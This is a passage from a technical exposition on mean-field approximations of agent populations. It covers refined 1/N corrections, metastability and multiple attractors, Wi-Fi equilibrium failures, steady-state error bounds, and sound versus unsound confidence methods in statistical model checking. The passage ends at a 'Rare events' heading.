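The leading part of the 1/N error is a number that one can compute and add to the prediction. In the sound/faulty model, the exact equation for the mean faulty fraction m contains the average of X², which equals m² plus the variance. The variance is approximately C/N, where C comes from the equation for the Gaussian fluctuations. This gives

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=F(m)-\frac{2C}{N}.$$

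Now write m = x + v/N, where x is the fluid limit, and keep only the terms of order 1/N. The result is

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=F'(x)\,v+\tfrac12F''(x)\,C,$$

with F′(x) = 1 − 4x and F″(x) = −4. The same equation holds for any smooth drift in one variable. The second term measures curvature: if the drift bends downwards, random fluctuations above and below x do not quite balance, and the average drift is slightly lower than the drift at the average.

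At equilibrium F′ = −1 and C = 1/2, so 0 = −v − 1 and v = −1. The refined mean-field approximation of the mean faulty fraction is therefore 0.5 − 1/N. The exact values in this table leave out the state with no faults, as in the previous section:

| N | Mean-field | Refined | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 45% | 42.8% |
| 50 | 50% | 48% | 47.6% |
| 100 | 50% | 49% | 48.9% |

The error of the refined value falls from about 0.35 percentage points at N = 50 to about 0.07 at N = 100. At N = 20 the error is more than two percentage points, because a population that small often comes close to having no faults, which an expansion around 50% does not capture.

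The correction changes with time. For a population that starts with 1% of its agents faulty, v is about −0.1 at time 1 and −23 at time 5. With 1,000 agents, the expected faulty fraction at time 5 is therefore about 35.3%, compared with 37.6% in the fluid limit. With 30,000 agents, the correction is less than 0.1 percentage points.

An example in slides by Gast (2022) provides an independent check of the formula. Agents learn a piece of information, either alone or from others, and then forget it. The informed fraction follows dx/dt = 1 − x² − x and settles at about 0.618. The equation for v gives a correction of −0.124/N, so the predicted fraction is 0.593 for 5 agents and 0.6168 for 100. Both predictions agree with the exact values Gast lists.

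Gast and Benny Van Houdt introduced the refined approximation for the long-run averages of continuous-time models. With several local states, the slope becomes the matrix of the drift's first derivatives, the curvature becomes the drift's second derivatives, and C is the covariance matrix. At equilibrium the calculation reduces to solving linear equations. Gast, Bortolussi and Tribastone extended the correction to fixed times in *Size Expansions of Mean Field Approximation* (2019).

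### Synchronous populations of 10 to 32 agents

For agents that move in step, Gast, Latella and Massink (2018), in *A Refined Mean Field Approximation of Synchronous Discrete-Time Population Models*, derived the correction as a recursion. With one variable and a mean-field map Φ, it is

$$W_{t+1}=\Gamma+A^2W_t,\qquad V_{t+1}=A\,V_t+\tfrac12B\,W_t.$$

A and B are the first and second derivatives of Φ at the current fraction. Γ/N is the variance that one tick adds, W/N is the total variance, and V/N is the correction to the mean. V and W start at zero. In the synchronous sound/faulty model at equilibrium, A = 0.9, B = −0.4 and Γ = 0.09, so W settles at 0.474 and V at −0.95. The mean is then about 0.5 − 0.95/N, close to the continuous-time value.

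Their first experiment modelled an epidemic among computers, each with four local states. With only 10 computers, the classical mean-field error in the fraction of susceptible computers could exceed 0.05 in a 500-tick run, while the refined error stayed below 0.01. After 1,000 ticks, the average susceptible fraction was 0.191 in simulation, 0.189 with the refined method and 0.164 with the classical method.

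Another model had 10 wireless sensors that sent data to 5 gateways. It measured the average response time, defined as the number of waiting sensors divided by the number that become ready to send per tick. The simulated value was almost 50% higher than the classical prediction. The refined method came much closer, provided that the correction was calculated for the ratio itself. Correcting the numerator and denominator separately and then dividing left most of the error, because the average of a ratio is not the same as the ratio of the averages.

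The refined approximation failed for a small population in a model where agents choose between two opinions. Random teams of three adopt their majority opinion until the whole population agrees. With 160 agents the refined approximation matched simulations well, but with 32 agents it hardly improved on the classical one. In a small population, chance can lead everyone to adopt the opinion that started in the minority, and a small correction to a single predicted path cannot represent two opposite outcomes.

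The refined approximation can also get worse with time. In a two-state model where disturbances die out very slowly, it was accurate only up to about tick 7 for 10 agents and tick 12 for 30. When a slightly different parameter value made disturbances die out exponentially, it was accurate at all times. The long-run error therefore depends on the stability of the equilibrium, which the next section covers.

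### When the limit hides a modelling error

*Refined Mean Field Analysis of the Gossip Shuffle Protocol* (Gast, Latella and Massink, 2020) tests the method on a realistic protocol in which each node stores a limited number of data items and regularly swaps a random selection with another node. The aim is to predict how many nodes hold a newly inserted item, and how many have ever seen it. The tests used networks of 100 to 2,500 nodes, so the results do not cover populations of 10 to 50.

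Earlier mean-field models worked very well for 25,000 nodes. With 2,500 nodes and one initial copy of the item, the classical approximation predicted that the item would reach the whole network just before tick 1,000, but in simulations of the protocol this happened near tick 1,500.

Adding the 1/N correction did not work with the existing model, which let each node gain or lose the item independently. In the protocol, a node discards an item only if its partner has a copy, so the network can never lose the last one. But the item often disappeared from the network in simulations of the model with 120 nodes.

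Gast and colleagues therefore built a new model with six local states. One represents a node that always holds the item. Others distinguish a swap, which leaves the number of copies unchanged, from a replication, which adds one. With this model, the refined approximation agreed well with simulations of the protocol for 100 nodes.

A correction of order 1/N requires a model that is correct to order 1/N, because two models with the same fluid limit can differ in how events in different agents depend on one another. This difference only appears in a finite population.

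For 2,500 nodes, the classical calculation took 0.5 seconds and the refined one 25 seconds. A fast simulation of the model took 7 minutes for 500 runs, and the simulator of the actual protocol took 3 hours and 42 minutes. The two approximations each take the same time regardless of the number of nodes.

### Populations in which every agent is different

The results so far assume that many agents follow the same rules. If every agent follows different rules, the fraction of agents in each state no longer determines what happens next. Allmeier and Gast instead track the probability that each particular agent is in each state. A population of n agents with two local states then needs 2n equations.

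Earlier researchers justified such equations by replacing each agent with C identical copies and letting C grow, which gave an error of order 1/C. A real population has only one copy of each agent, and for C = 1 that result gives no guarantee. Allmeier and Gast prove that at any fixed time the error is nevertheless of order 1/n for the classical approximation and 1/n² for the refined one, where n is the total number of agents, regardless of how many of them are alike.

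The theorem requires every pair of agents to interact at a rate of at most a constant divided by n. This excludes the sparse contact networks that Dionigi and Keliger study, because an agent with 20 fixed contacts interacts with each of them at a rate of order 1/20, no matter how large the population is.

Allmeier and Gast measured the error in a model of a computer cache. The n data items have different popularities, and a request for an item moves it up through two lists while a random item moves down. For small n they could calculate the exact long-run probabilities and compare three methods:

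| n | Mean-field error | Refined error | Error of a simulation with 10⁸ requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0142 | 0.00197 | 0.00026 |
| 20 | 0.0074 | 0.00049 | 0.00043 |
| 30 | 0.0050 | 0.00022 | 0.00047 |
| 40 | 0.0038 | 0.00012 | 0.00055 |
| 50 | 0.0031 | 0.00008 | 0.00055 |

The mean-field error is close to 0.15/n throughout, and the refined error is close to 0.2/n². From n = 30 onwards, the refined approximation is more accurate than the simulation, and it takes up to 30 milliseconds, while the simulation takes about 5 seconds. These are long-run values and the theorems cover only fixed times, so the table supports the same rates in a case the proof does not cover.

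A second experiment modelled 10 to 40 servers of different speeds, with each new job joining the shorter of two randomly chosen queues. The refined approximation of the average queue length lay within the confidence interval of the simulations. When Allmeier and Gast gave every server the average speed instead, the error hardly fell as the number of servers grew. Even with the correct speeds, both the classical and the refined approximation underestimated how often very long queues occur, so they would be too optimistic for an operator worried about rare overloads.

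The correction takes a lot of computation when every agent is different, because the number of equations grows with the square of n. Following the cache model up to time 1,000 took 14 seconds for 100 items and did not finish within 30 seconds for 300. For 30,000 different agents with two states each, the classical approximation would need 60,000 equations and the correction about 3.6 billion more. Grouping similar agents into a few classes removes this problem but ignores the differences within each class.

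### Why an order of convergence is not a certificate

Saying that the error is of order 1/N means that it is at most K/N for some constant K, but does not give K. A bound of 1,000,000/N is also of order 1/N, yet it is useless for a population of 30,000 agents. Allmeier and Gast note that their constants depend on the number of local states, the rates and the time. In the sound/faulty model, the leading constant of the 1/N error is 0.1 at time 1, 23 at time 5 and 1 at equilibrium.

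The refined approximation calculates the leading constant, but the size of the remainder is again unknown. The remainder is small in the cache experiments, but that does not show it will be small for other rates. Exact values for comparison are available only when the population is small or the model is unusually simple.

The sound/faulty model has a better bound, with no constant to find. The mean satisfies dm/dt = F(m) − 2 × variance, and a variance is never negative, so the mean can never rise faster than the fluid equation allows. In a population of any size that starts at x(0), the expected faulty fraction is therefore at most x(t) at every time t. Any error in using x(t) for this fraction is an overestimate, which is safer if the operator is concerned about faults.

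A bound in the other direction follows from the earlier bound on the squared gap, which also limits the variance. It shows that the expected fraction lies below the fluid limit by at most

$$\frac{1.125\,(e^{T}-1)^2}{N}.$$

At T = 1 the bound is 3.3/N, or 0.01 percentage points for 30,000 agents, while the true gap is about 0.1/N. At T = 5 the bound is about 24,000/N, or 81 percentage points for 30,000 agents, while the true gap is about 23/N.

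## Long-run behaviour and when the limit misleads

Every bound in the previous section holds only up to a fixed time T. Many properties worth verifying have no deadline, such as "the faults eventually disappear", "at least 40% of the agents always stay sound" or "in the long run, half of the agents are faulty". Kurtz's theorem is not enough to verify them, because it holds for a fixed T as N grows, and there may be no population size at which the fluid limit is accurate at all times.

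### Every finite population recovers

In the sound/faulty model, the differential equation converges to 50% faulty, but a finite population eventually loses all its faults with probability 1. After that, no new fault can appear. Whatever the number of faulty agents, there is some chance that all of them recover within the next time unit without spreading a fault. Let p be the smallest of these chances. The probability that faults survive for k time units is at most (1 − p)^k, which tends to zero as k grows.

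The answer to "what fraction is faulty in the long run?" therefore depends on which limit comes first:

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\lim_{t\to\infty}E[X^N(t)]=0,\qquad \lim_{t\to\infty}\lim_{N\to\infty}E[X^N(t)]=\tfrac12.$$

The gap between the two answers matters only if the faults die out soon enough for anyone to notice. With j faulty agents, spread happens 2(1 − j/N) times as often as recovery. To fall from N/2 faults to none, the population has to move against this ratio at every step, and the chance of doing so is roughly the product of the inverse ratios. The logarithm of that product is about −N times the integral of ln(2(1 − x)) from 0 to 1/2, which equals ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.193. The standard asymptotic formula for the mean time until the last fault disappears has the same exponent:

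$$\tau\approx 2\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{N}}\;e^{(\ln 2-1/2)N}.$$

The exact mean comes from adding up the expected times to go from each number of faults to one fewer. Both columns here assume that half of the agents are faulty at the start:

| N | Formula | Exact mean | If a fault lasts an hour on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53 | 68 | 3 days |
| 50 | 11,000 | 12,000 | 17 months |
| 100 | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 15,000 years |

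For 30,000 agents the formula gives a number with about 2,500 digits.

With 100 agents, the true long-run value is zero, but the system takes so long to reach it that 50% is the right answer to any question an operator is likely to ask. The 50% state is called metastable because it lasts very long but not for ever. With 20 agents, the right answer depends on the horizon. The faults disappear within ten hours about one time in ten and within a week about nine times in ten, so a weekly forecast of 50% would usually be wrong. A practical test is to compare the planning horizon with the mean extinction time.

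### Several attractors

An attractor is a point or cycle to which solutions of the differential equation converge. If there are several, the starting point decides which one the fluid limit approaches. Cohen and Huffman (2025), in *Uniform-in-Time Convergence Rates to a Nonlinear Markov Chain*, give an example with two local states, which we can call A and B. If x is the fraction of agents in A, agents leave A at rate x² + x + 1 and leave B at rate 31x² − 18x + 3. The drift simplifies to

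$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-32\left(x-\tfrac14\right)\left(x-\tfrac12\right)\left(x-\tfrac34\right).$$

Solutions that start below one half go to 25%, and those that start above it go to 75%. Every rate stays between 0.38 and 16, so no agent gets stuck in a state. For an ordinary Markov chain with constant rates, that would guarantee a single long-run distribution.

In a finite population, random fluctuations eventually carry the fraction across the boundary at one half. The calculation used for extinction gives a mean escape time that grows like e^(0.023N) from 75% and like e^(0.070N) from 25%. If 60% of the agents start in A, a population of 1,000 stays near 75% for about 2 × 10¹⁰ time units. A population of 100 leaves after roughly 20 time units and then spends thousands near 25%. In the long run, both populations spend nearly all their time near 25%, although the fluid limit from the same start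 settles at 75%.

The starting split that separates two outcomes can be far from even. In the two-opinion model of Gast and colleagues from the previous section, agents who have just adopted an opinion act on it for a while before they can join a new team. If acting on opinion B takes four times as long as acting on A, a large population will settle on A from a starting share of just over 20%, because supporters of B are more often unavailable when teams form. Some populations of language models, covered in a later section, also have two stable outcomes.

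### Solving only for the equilibrium

A common shortcut is to set the drift to zero, solve for the equilibrium and report it as the long-run state. Engineers have done this for Wi-Fi since 2000. Wireless nodes share a channel, and transmissions in the same time slot collide. Each node is in one of several backoff stages, and the stage determines its probability of transmitting in a slot. A success returns the node to the first stage, while a collision moves it to the next stage, or from the last back to the first. The usual analysis assumes that every transmission collides with the same constant probability. This probability determines how often nodes transmit, which in turn determines the collision probability. This gives one equation in one unknown, whose solutions are the equilibria of the mean-field differential equation.

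Cho, Le Boudec and Jiang (2011), in *On the Asymptotic Validity of the Decoupling Assumption*, found networks for which this analysis fails. One has 1,200 identical nodes with 13 backoff stages, and its equation has three solutions, with collision probabilities of 0.540, 0.828 and 0.952. The middle one is unstable. In a simulation of 120 million slots, the network stayed near one of the outer values for a very long time, then suddenly jumped to the other. The average over the whole run was 0.832. Comparing only this average with the three solutions would suggest the middle one, where the network spends hardly any time.

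Their second network has two classes of 640 nodes, each with its own transmission probabilities for 21 stages. This time the equation has exactly one solution, 0.912, but this equilibrium is unstable, and the solutions of the differential equation converge to a cycle around it. The simulated collision probability rose and fell with a period of 19,000 to 20,000 slots and averaged 0.869, so even a unique solution can be inaccurate, contrary to what many researchers had assumed.

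Both networks have unusual settings that make a node transmit more often after its first collision, whereas the real protocol makes it transmit less often. Cho and colleagues call the second example rare, but it still refutes the general rule that one solution is enough.

A cycle also makes individual agents dependent in the long run. Two nodes in a very large network behave independently at a known point of the cycle. For an observer who arrives at a random moment, without knowing the point of the cycle, the two nodes are correlated because they share the same busy periods. Fast simulation remains valid up to any fixed time from a known start, but it does not give the joint long-run distribution of two agents.

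### What fixed-time convergence does imply

Benaïm and Le Boudec (2011), in *On Mean Field Convergence and Stationary Regime*, proved that if the stationary distributions of the population converge as N grows, their limit must be invariant for the differential equation. A stationary distribution is one that does not change over time if the population starts in it. A distribution is invariant for the differential equation if a solution whose starting point is drawn from it has the same distribution at every later time.

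If a population starts in its stationary distribution, its distribution is unchanged after a time t. For large N the population follows the differential equation almost exactly over that time, so the equation must also leave the limiting distribution unchanged.

The theorem does not determine which invariant distribution is the limit. In the sound/faulty model, "always 0%", "always 50%" and any random choice between them are all invariant. The finite populations converge to "always 0%", which is an unstable equilibrium, so discarding unstable equilibria can give the wrong answer. If a population's differential equation has one stable cycle and one unstable equilibrium, the limiting distribution may be spread along the cycle.

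Reversible processes, which look statistically the same whether time runs forwards or backwards, are an exception. *The Stationary Behaviour of Fluid Limits of Reversible Processes is Concentrated on Stationary Points* (2010) shows that their long-run behaviour in the limit concentrates on stationary points, or equilibria. The limit therefore cannot cycle, though it may have several equilibria.

If all solutions converge to the same point, the only invariant distribution is the one concentrated there. Benaïm and Le Boudec show that the stationary distributions then converge to this distribution, so the large-population and long-run limits can be exchanged. The sound/faulty model fails this condition only because a solution that starts at zero stays at zero.

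The exception disappears if sound agents also become faulty spontaneously, at rate 0.001. The drift at zero is then positive, and every solution converges to 50.05% faulty. In the stationary distribution, a population of 100 has no faulty agents with probability about 1 in 8 million. For a population of 20 that probability is about 61%, because a new fault arises only once in 50 time units and often dies out. The limits can now be exchanged, but the fluid limit is still a poor approximation for 20 agents.

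### Error bounds in the steady state

Ying (2015), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Mean-Field Models*, obtained a rate. The theorem assumes that a population can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent extinction. It also requires that:

- event rates and jump sizes scale with N as in Kurtz's theorem;
- the drift is exactly the same function for every N, and is twice continuously differentiable;
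- every solution of the differential equation converges to a single equilibrium x*, and solutions that start near x* approach it exponentially fast.

In the steady state, the average squared distance between the occupancy measure and x* is then of order 1/N, so the typical distance is of order 1/√N.

The proof uses Stein's method, a technique for bounding the distance between probability distributions:

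1. For each starting point, follow the differential equation and add up the squared distance from x* over all future time. Call this total G. Along a solution, G falls at a rate equal to the current squared distance.
2. In the steady state, the average of G over the random population does not change, so the jumps of the population change G by zero on average.
3. The average squared distance therefore equals the average difference between the effect of the jumps on G and the effect of the differential equation on G.
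4. As in the earlier argument for expected values, the parts proportional to the jump size cancel, and what remains is of order 1/N.

The sound/faulty model with rare spontaneous faults gives a numerical example of these steps. A small gap y from 50% shrinks like ye^(−t), so G = y²/2. The differential equation lowers G at rate y², while the random jumps, which have size 1/N and happen at a rate of about N, raise it by about 1/(2N) per time unit. These effects balance on average, so the mean of y² is 1/(2N), the same variance as in the linear noise approximation.

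The calculation leaves out visits to the fault-free state. These hardly matter at N = 100, but at N = 20 the true mean squared distance is about 0.17, nearly seven times 1/(2N). Ying's theorem is correct in both cases, since it establishes only that some constant exists.

Exponential stability makes G finite and smooth. Another two-state example from Cohen and Huffman lacks it. Its drift is −32(x − ½)³, so all solutions converge to the single equilibrium at 50%, but the gap shrinks only like 1/√t. The squared gap therefore shrinks like 1/t, whose sum over all time is infinite, so step 1 fails. The limits can still be exchanged, but the error falls much more slowly as N grows. Balancing the weak drift against the noise gives a typical gap of order N^(−1/4), or about 3.5 percentage points for 10,000 agents, compared with 0.7 in the sound/faulty model.

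The synchronous two-state model in which the refined approximation of Gast and colleagues got worse with time shows a similar slowdown. By fitting a curve to exact results, they estimated that the long-run mean is 2/3 − 0.0975/√N + 0.14/N, so it differs from the limit of 2/3 by order 1/√N instead of 1/N. For synchronous models whose single attractor is exponentially stable, they proved that the limits of large N and long time can be exchanged even for the 1/N correction, so the refined approximation also works in the steady state.

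### One error bound for all times

Ying's bound covers only the steady state, and the bounds of the previous section worsen with T. Cohen and Huffman close the gap between them. They prove that for any sufficiently smooth function Φ of the occupancy measure,

$$\sup_{t\ge 0}\left|E\left[\Phi(X^N(t))\right]-\Phi(x(t))\right|\le\frac{C}{N},$$

where C does not depend on t or N. The agents must start independently of one another with the same distribution, and the rates must be smooth. The main assumption is that the distance between any two solutions is at most c·e^(−λt) times their initial distance, for fixed constants c and λ > 0. The effect of a change in the starting point must also vary smoothly, in a way that does not get worse with time.

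The constants can be large. In the sound/faulty model with spontaneous faults at rate 0.001, faults multiply while they are rare, so the distance between two solutions that start close to zero grows by a factor of up to 126 before it shrinks. This means c is at least 126.

The theorem concerns an average at each moment, so it does not cover properties that must always hold. A finite population that can reach every state will eventually do so. With spontaneous faults, even a population of 10,000 will at some point have more than 55% of its agents faulty. Exponential stability supports the weaker claim that the probability of exceeding 55% is tiny at any given time. For an "always" property, an operator needs either a time limit on the property or an exact proof that the bad state is unreachable.

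### Populations in which agents differ

Ying (2026), in *Steady-State Approximation Error of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models*, extends the steady-state result to agents that each have their own parameters, drawn at random from some distribution. The average squared error is again of order 1/N, whether the equilibrium is computed from the parameters actually drawn or from the distribution alone.

Allmeier and Gast had already bounded the error in each agent's probabilities at fixed times. Ying points out that this does not bound the error in the fraction of agents in each state. If a single coin toss decided whether all agents were faulty or none were, a model could give each agent's probability of being faulty exactly, but the fraction of faulty agents would be either 0 or 1.

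Besides stability, the effect of changing any single agent's state on the occupancy measure must now remain small, in a precise sense, when summed over all future time. Using only the distribution also requires the equilibrium to depend smoothly on it.

Ying verifies these conditions for an epidemic in which each agent has its own susceptibility, uniform between 0 and 1, and outside infections arrive at rate α. The constant in the second condition is 2/α² + 1/(2α), which is 9 for α = 0.5 but about 20,000 for α = 0.01. This increase comes from the method of proof, since the infection in this model would die out quickly even without outside infections. Ying states that ChatGPT generated most of the proofs and that the author verified them. The paper is a recent preprint, so independent checks would be useful.

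### How hard stability is to check

With two local states, convergence is easy to check. The drift depends only on the fraction of agents in one of the states. If the drift is positive below a single point and negative above it, every solution converges to that point. If the slope of the drift there is also negative, the convergence is exponential.

Local stability remains easy to check with more states. A program computes the matrix of the drift's derivatives at the equilibrium, and the equilibrium is exponentially stable if all the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts. A laptop can do this for hundreds of local states. This check would have shown that the equilibrium in the second Wi-Fi network is unstable, but it would not have found the cycle.

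Proving that every solution converges to the equilibrium is difficult. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every solution until the solution reaches the equilibrium, and there is no general recipe for finding one. Cho and colleagues proved that a Wi-Fi network of N identical nodes is stable if no node ever transmits with a probability above 1/N per slot. For two classes of nodes, they conjectured the same from extensive simulations but could not prove it. They also left open whether stability holds whenever nodes never transmit more often after a collision.

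Cohen and Huffman replace the nonlinear problem with a linear one, in which it is enough to show that small disturbances decay exponentially along every solution, even with an additional input. From this they derive simple conditions on the rates. They also cite Butkovsky's discrete-time result, which guarantees a single attractor if the agents influence one another weakly enough. When interactions are strong, the fluid limit can be chaotic with only four local states. They show this by constructing a population whose fluid limit follows the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaotic motion.

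An analyst who has no proof that all solutions of the differential equation reach the same point can solve it from many starting points and see where the solutions go. If the fraction of agents in each local state is a multiple of 10%, there are 286 starting points for four local states, 92,378 for ten and about 20 million for twenty. Even if all 20 million solutions reach the same point, solutions that start in a small region between the grid points could go to another attractor.

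## Statistical model checking by simulated runs

Sampling starting points for the differential equation cannot rule out an unseen attractor. Statistical model checking instead simulates the population itself many times with different random numbers, checks whether a property holds in each run, and estimates the property's probability from the share of runs in which it holds. Because the simulation uses the real population size N, the estimate has no mean-field error, but it does have a sampling error, which shrinks with more runs.

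### Simulating and judging a run

*Efficient Parallel Statistical Model Checking of Biochemical Networks* (Ballarini, Forlin and colleagues, 2009) uses Gillespie's algorithm, the standard simulation method for population Markov chains. The algorithm repeatedly draws a random waiting time and a random event from the current rates, then updates the counts and the clock, so it never has to build the graph of all states. For this reason, the *Statistical Model Checking* page in the manual for PRISM, a widely used model checker, recommends sampling for very large models.

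The property needs a time bound so that a finite run is enough to decide it. Ballarini and colleagues check the property while the simulation runs and stop each run as soon as the answer is clear. For the property "more than 55% of the agents are faulty at some moment in the next 5 time units", a run can end the first time the faulty fraction passes 55%.

The method in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) requires only a way to generate runs, so it also works for systems that are not Markov chains, such as those with agents whose tasks take a fixed time.

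### How many runs are enough

Let p be the true probability of the property and p̂ the share of n independent runs that have it. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, review the ways to relate the two. The simplest is a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959: the probability that p̂ is too high by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²), and the same bound holds for p̂ being too low. An analyst who accepts a total error probability of δ can allow δ/2 on each side, which gives

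$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, the formula gives 18,445 runs. The population size N does not appear in the formula because each run gives one yes or no, however many agents take part. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of runs.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution of the count. It contains every value of p for which the probability of a count at or above the observed one and the probability of a count at or below it are both at least δ/2. Budde and colleagues calculate that it needs at most 9,701 runs for the same precision, and recommend it over Okamoto's bound.

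If an unwanted event has probability p in each run, the chance that it never occurs in n runs is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1%, this chance falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 runs without the event exclude any probability above 1% with 95% confidence. *SMC-ES* (2026) uses a guarantee of this form to check automatically generated control policies. Its algorithm either finds a counterexample or bounds the failure probability with a stated confidence.

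### Testing a threshold one run at a time

CSL formulas ask only whether a probability is above or below a threshold, and this often takes far fewer runs than estimating the probability. Take the property "with probability at least 0.9, at most 55% of the agents are faulty at time 5", in a population that starts with half of its agents faulty. Younes and Simmons check such properties with Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The user chooses three numbers:

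- α is the largest acceptable probability of rejecting a true property.
- β is the largest acceptable probability of accepting a false one.
- The indifference region is a band around the threshold, here from 0.89 to 0.91, within which either answer is acceptable.

After m runs, of which s had at most 55% faulty, the test compares how well the two edges of the band explain the results:

$$R=\left(\frac{0.89}{0.91}\right)^{s}\left(\frac{0.11}{0.09}\right)^{m-s}.$$

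Each good run lowers R by about 2% and each bad run raises it by about 22%. The test accepts the property once R is at most β/(1 − α) and rejects it once R is at least (1 − β)/α. Otherwise it asks for another run. With α = β = 0.05 the limits are 1/19 and 19. (They involve a slight approximation, which Younes and Simmons acknowledge.)

With 1,000 agents the true probability is 99%, and the test accepts the property after about 150 runs on average. With 100 agents it is 82%, and the test rejects the property after about 160. The test needs the most runs, about 1,900 on average, when the true probability is close to 90%.

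Das and Prabhakar (2022), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL\**, object that Wald's test assumes the true probability lies outside the indifference region, which the user cannot know. They instead start from a prior distribution over the possible probabilities and update it after each run. Their method does not need this assumption for formulas without nesting, and in their robot simulations it needed fewer samples than Wald's test. The assumption does no harm if the user would accept either answer when the true probability lies inside the indifference region.

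Nested formulas take much more computation to check. To decide whether an inner probability formula holds in a state, the program has to run a separate set of simulations from that state, and the result may be wrong. Younes and Simmons adjust the outer test for these errors, but in the worst case an until formula must divide the permitted error among all the states on the path. With 30,000 agents at equilibrium, a run of five time units passes through about 150,000 states.

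### Agents in one run are not independent samples

The agents in a run share its chance events, so a run with 1,000 agents does not provide 1,000 independent observations. In the earlier example of first faults within two time units, the share of agents affected averages 11.2% and has a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points between runs, compared with 1.0 if the agents were independent.

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate this average to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. By the normal approximation, that takes about 3,800 independent yes-or-no observations. An analyst who counts every agent as an independent observation will stop after four runs, when the standard error is still 2.4 points, but reaching the desired precision takes about 90 runs.

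Observing all the agents is still worthwhile as long as each run counts as one sample. The shares from different runs are independent numbers between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality, which extends Okamoto's bound to such numbers, applies. Observing only one agent per run would take the full 3,800 runs.

Common noise limits how much information a larger population adds to a simulated run. If a supervisor switches at random between a lax and a strict mode, a run with a million agents still contains only one history of the supervisor, so it provides little evidence of how often the bad histories occur.

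Agents that do not affect one another are an exception. Das and Prabhakar model robots that walk at random on a grid, with each robot's path a separate run of the same Markov chain. The properties concern several paths at once, such as whether two robots collide.

Runs are independent only if the simulator starts each one afresh. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes how MultiVeStA, a statistical model checker that attaches to existing simulators, resets the simulator and gives it a new random seed before every run. The operator of a deployed population cannot do this and usually has a single long run. *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* deals with systems that nobody can run on demand. An analyst can still draw conclusions from existing runs of such systems, but cannot control the probability of a wrong answer.

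### Tools that miss their stated confidence

Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its interval contains the true probability at least as often as the stated confidence level, whatever that probability is. Many common intervals are unsound because they treat the count as Gaussian. The textbook version, the Wald interval, is p̂ plus or minus a multiple of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). Suppose the true probability of a fault is 2% and the analyst makes 50 runs. With probability 36%, no run has a fault, so p̂ is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. A 90% interval therefore misses the true probability at least 36% of the time. The same happens with 10,000 runs if the true probability is 1 in 10,000, so making more runs does not prevent the problem for rare events.

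The Wilson interval, which Ballarini and colleagues chose, performs better in small samples. Budde and colleagues still class it as unsound because its coverage falls below the nominal level for some values of p.

A tool can also recalculate the interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough, which is called the Chow–Robbins method. Its coverage approaches the stated confidence as the required width goes to zero, but can be lower at any given width. The interval is narrowest when p̂ is close to 0 or 1, so the method tends to stop when chance has pushed p̂ towards either value.

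The survey covers the default settings of the tools that Budde and colleagues knew of. For a fixed number of runs, 5 of 8 tools used a sound method. When the tool itself decided how many runs to make, only 2 of 10 did, and both used Okamoto's bound. These are some of the better-known tools:

| Tool | Fixed number of runs | Fixed precision |
|---|---|---|
| COSMOS | Clopper–Pearson, sound | Chow–Robbins, unsound |
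| MultiVeStA | no such setting | Chow–Robbins, unsound |
| Plasma Lab | Okamoto, sound | Okamoto, sound |
| PRISM | Student's t, unsound | sequential Student's t, unsound |
| UPPAAL SMC | Clopper–Pearson, sound | sequential Clopper–Pearson, unsound |

An unsound method's shortfall is usually small when the probability is near one half and there are thousands of runs. It is largest near 0 and 1, which is where the probabilities in safety requirements usually lie.

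Estimating average values needs extra care because a rare outcome can dominate the average. Budde and colleagues tested a model whose expected value comes entirely from an outcome with probability 1 in 1,000. With 500 runs, a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 39% of the time, which is about how often 500 runs include the rare outcome.

If the cost has a known maximum, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sound interval. For an agent that can lose at most 500 dollars in a run, 18,445 runs are enough to estimate the average loss to within 5 dollars, or 1% of the range. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the whole distribution of the cost at once, and it gives an interval that is never wider and can be half as wide.

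### Inspecting results while runs accumulate

People rarely fix the number of runs in advance. They look at the estimate after 100 runs, again after 200, and stop when it seems precise enough. Each 95% interval is wrong at most 5% of the time, but the probability that at least one of them is wrong can be higher. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that for the usual kinds of interval, including Clopper–Pearson, there are true probabilities and confidence levels for which an analyst who keeps looking forever will see a wrong interval with probability 1. They found that most earlier work on their problem does not account for repeated looks, which invalidates the published proofs.

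One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the looks. The i-th look might receive a share of 6/(π²i²), since these shares add up to 1. This is sound but wasteful, because it treats each look as a new experiment even though successive looks share most of their data.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, that are all correct at the same time with the stated confidence. Kueffner and colleagues build several. One kind keeps a score for every candidate value q of the probability:

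1. Every score starts at 1.
2. Before each run, the program uses the earlier runs to predict how likely a fault is.
3. After the run, it multiplies the score of q by the probability that the prediction gave to the actual outcome and divides it by the probability that q gives to that outcome.
4. It discards every q whose score has reached 1/δ. The remaining values form the interval.

If q is the true value, its expected score stays at 1 however accurate the predictions are. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this score ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The true value therefore has probability at least 1 − δ of never being rejected, and the analyst may stop at any time for any reason.

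This freedom requires more runs. If the predicted probability of a fault after t clean runs is 1/(t + 2), as in one of their versions, the score of q = 1% reaches 20 after 984 clean runs, whereas 299 are enough if the analyst fixes the number beforehand.

In experiments on standard benchmark models, the tool needed on average about one fiftieth of the samples of the earlier sound method. The earlier method estimates the probability of every step in the model, and part of the gain comes from steering the sampling towards the states that matter. Someone who simulates a whole population and records one yes or no per run should not expect as large a reduction, but may still check the results before sampling ends.

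### Rare events

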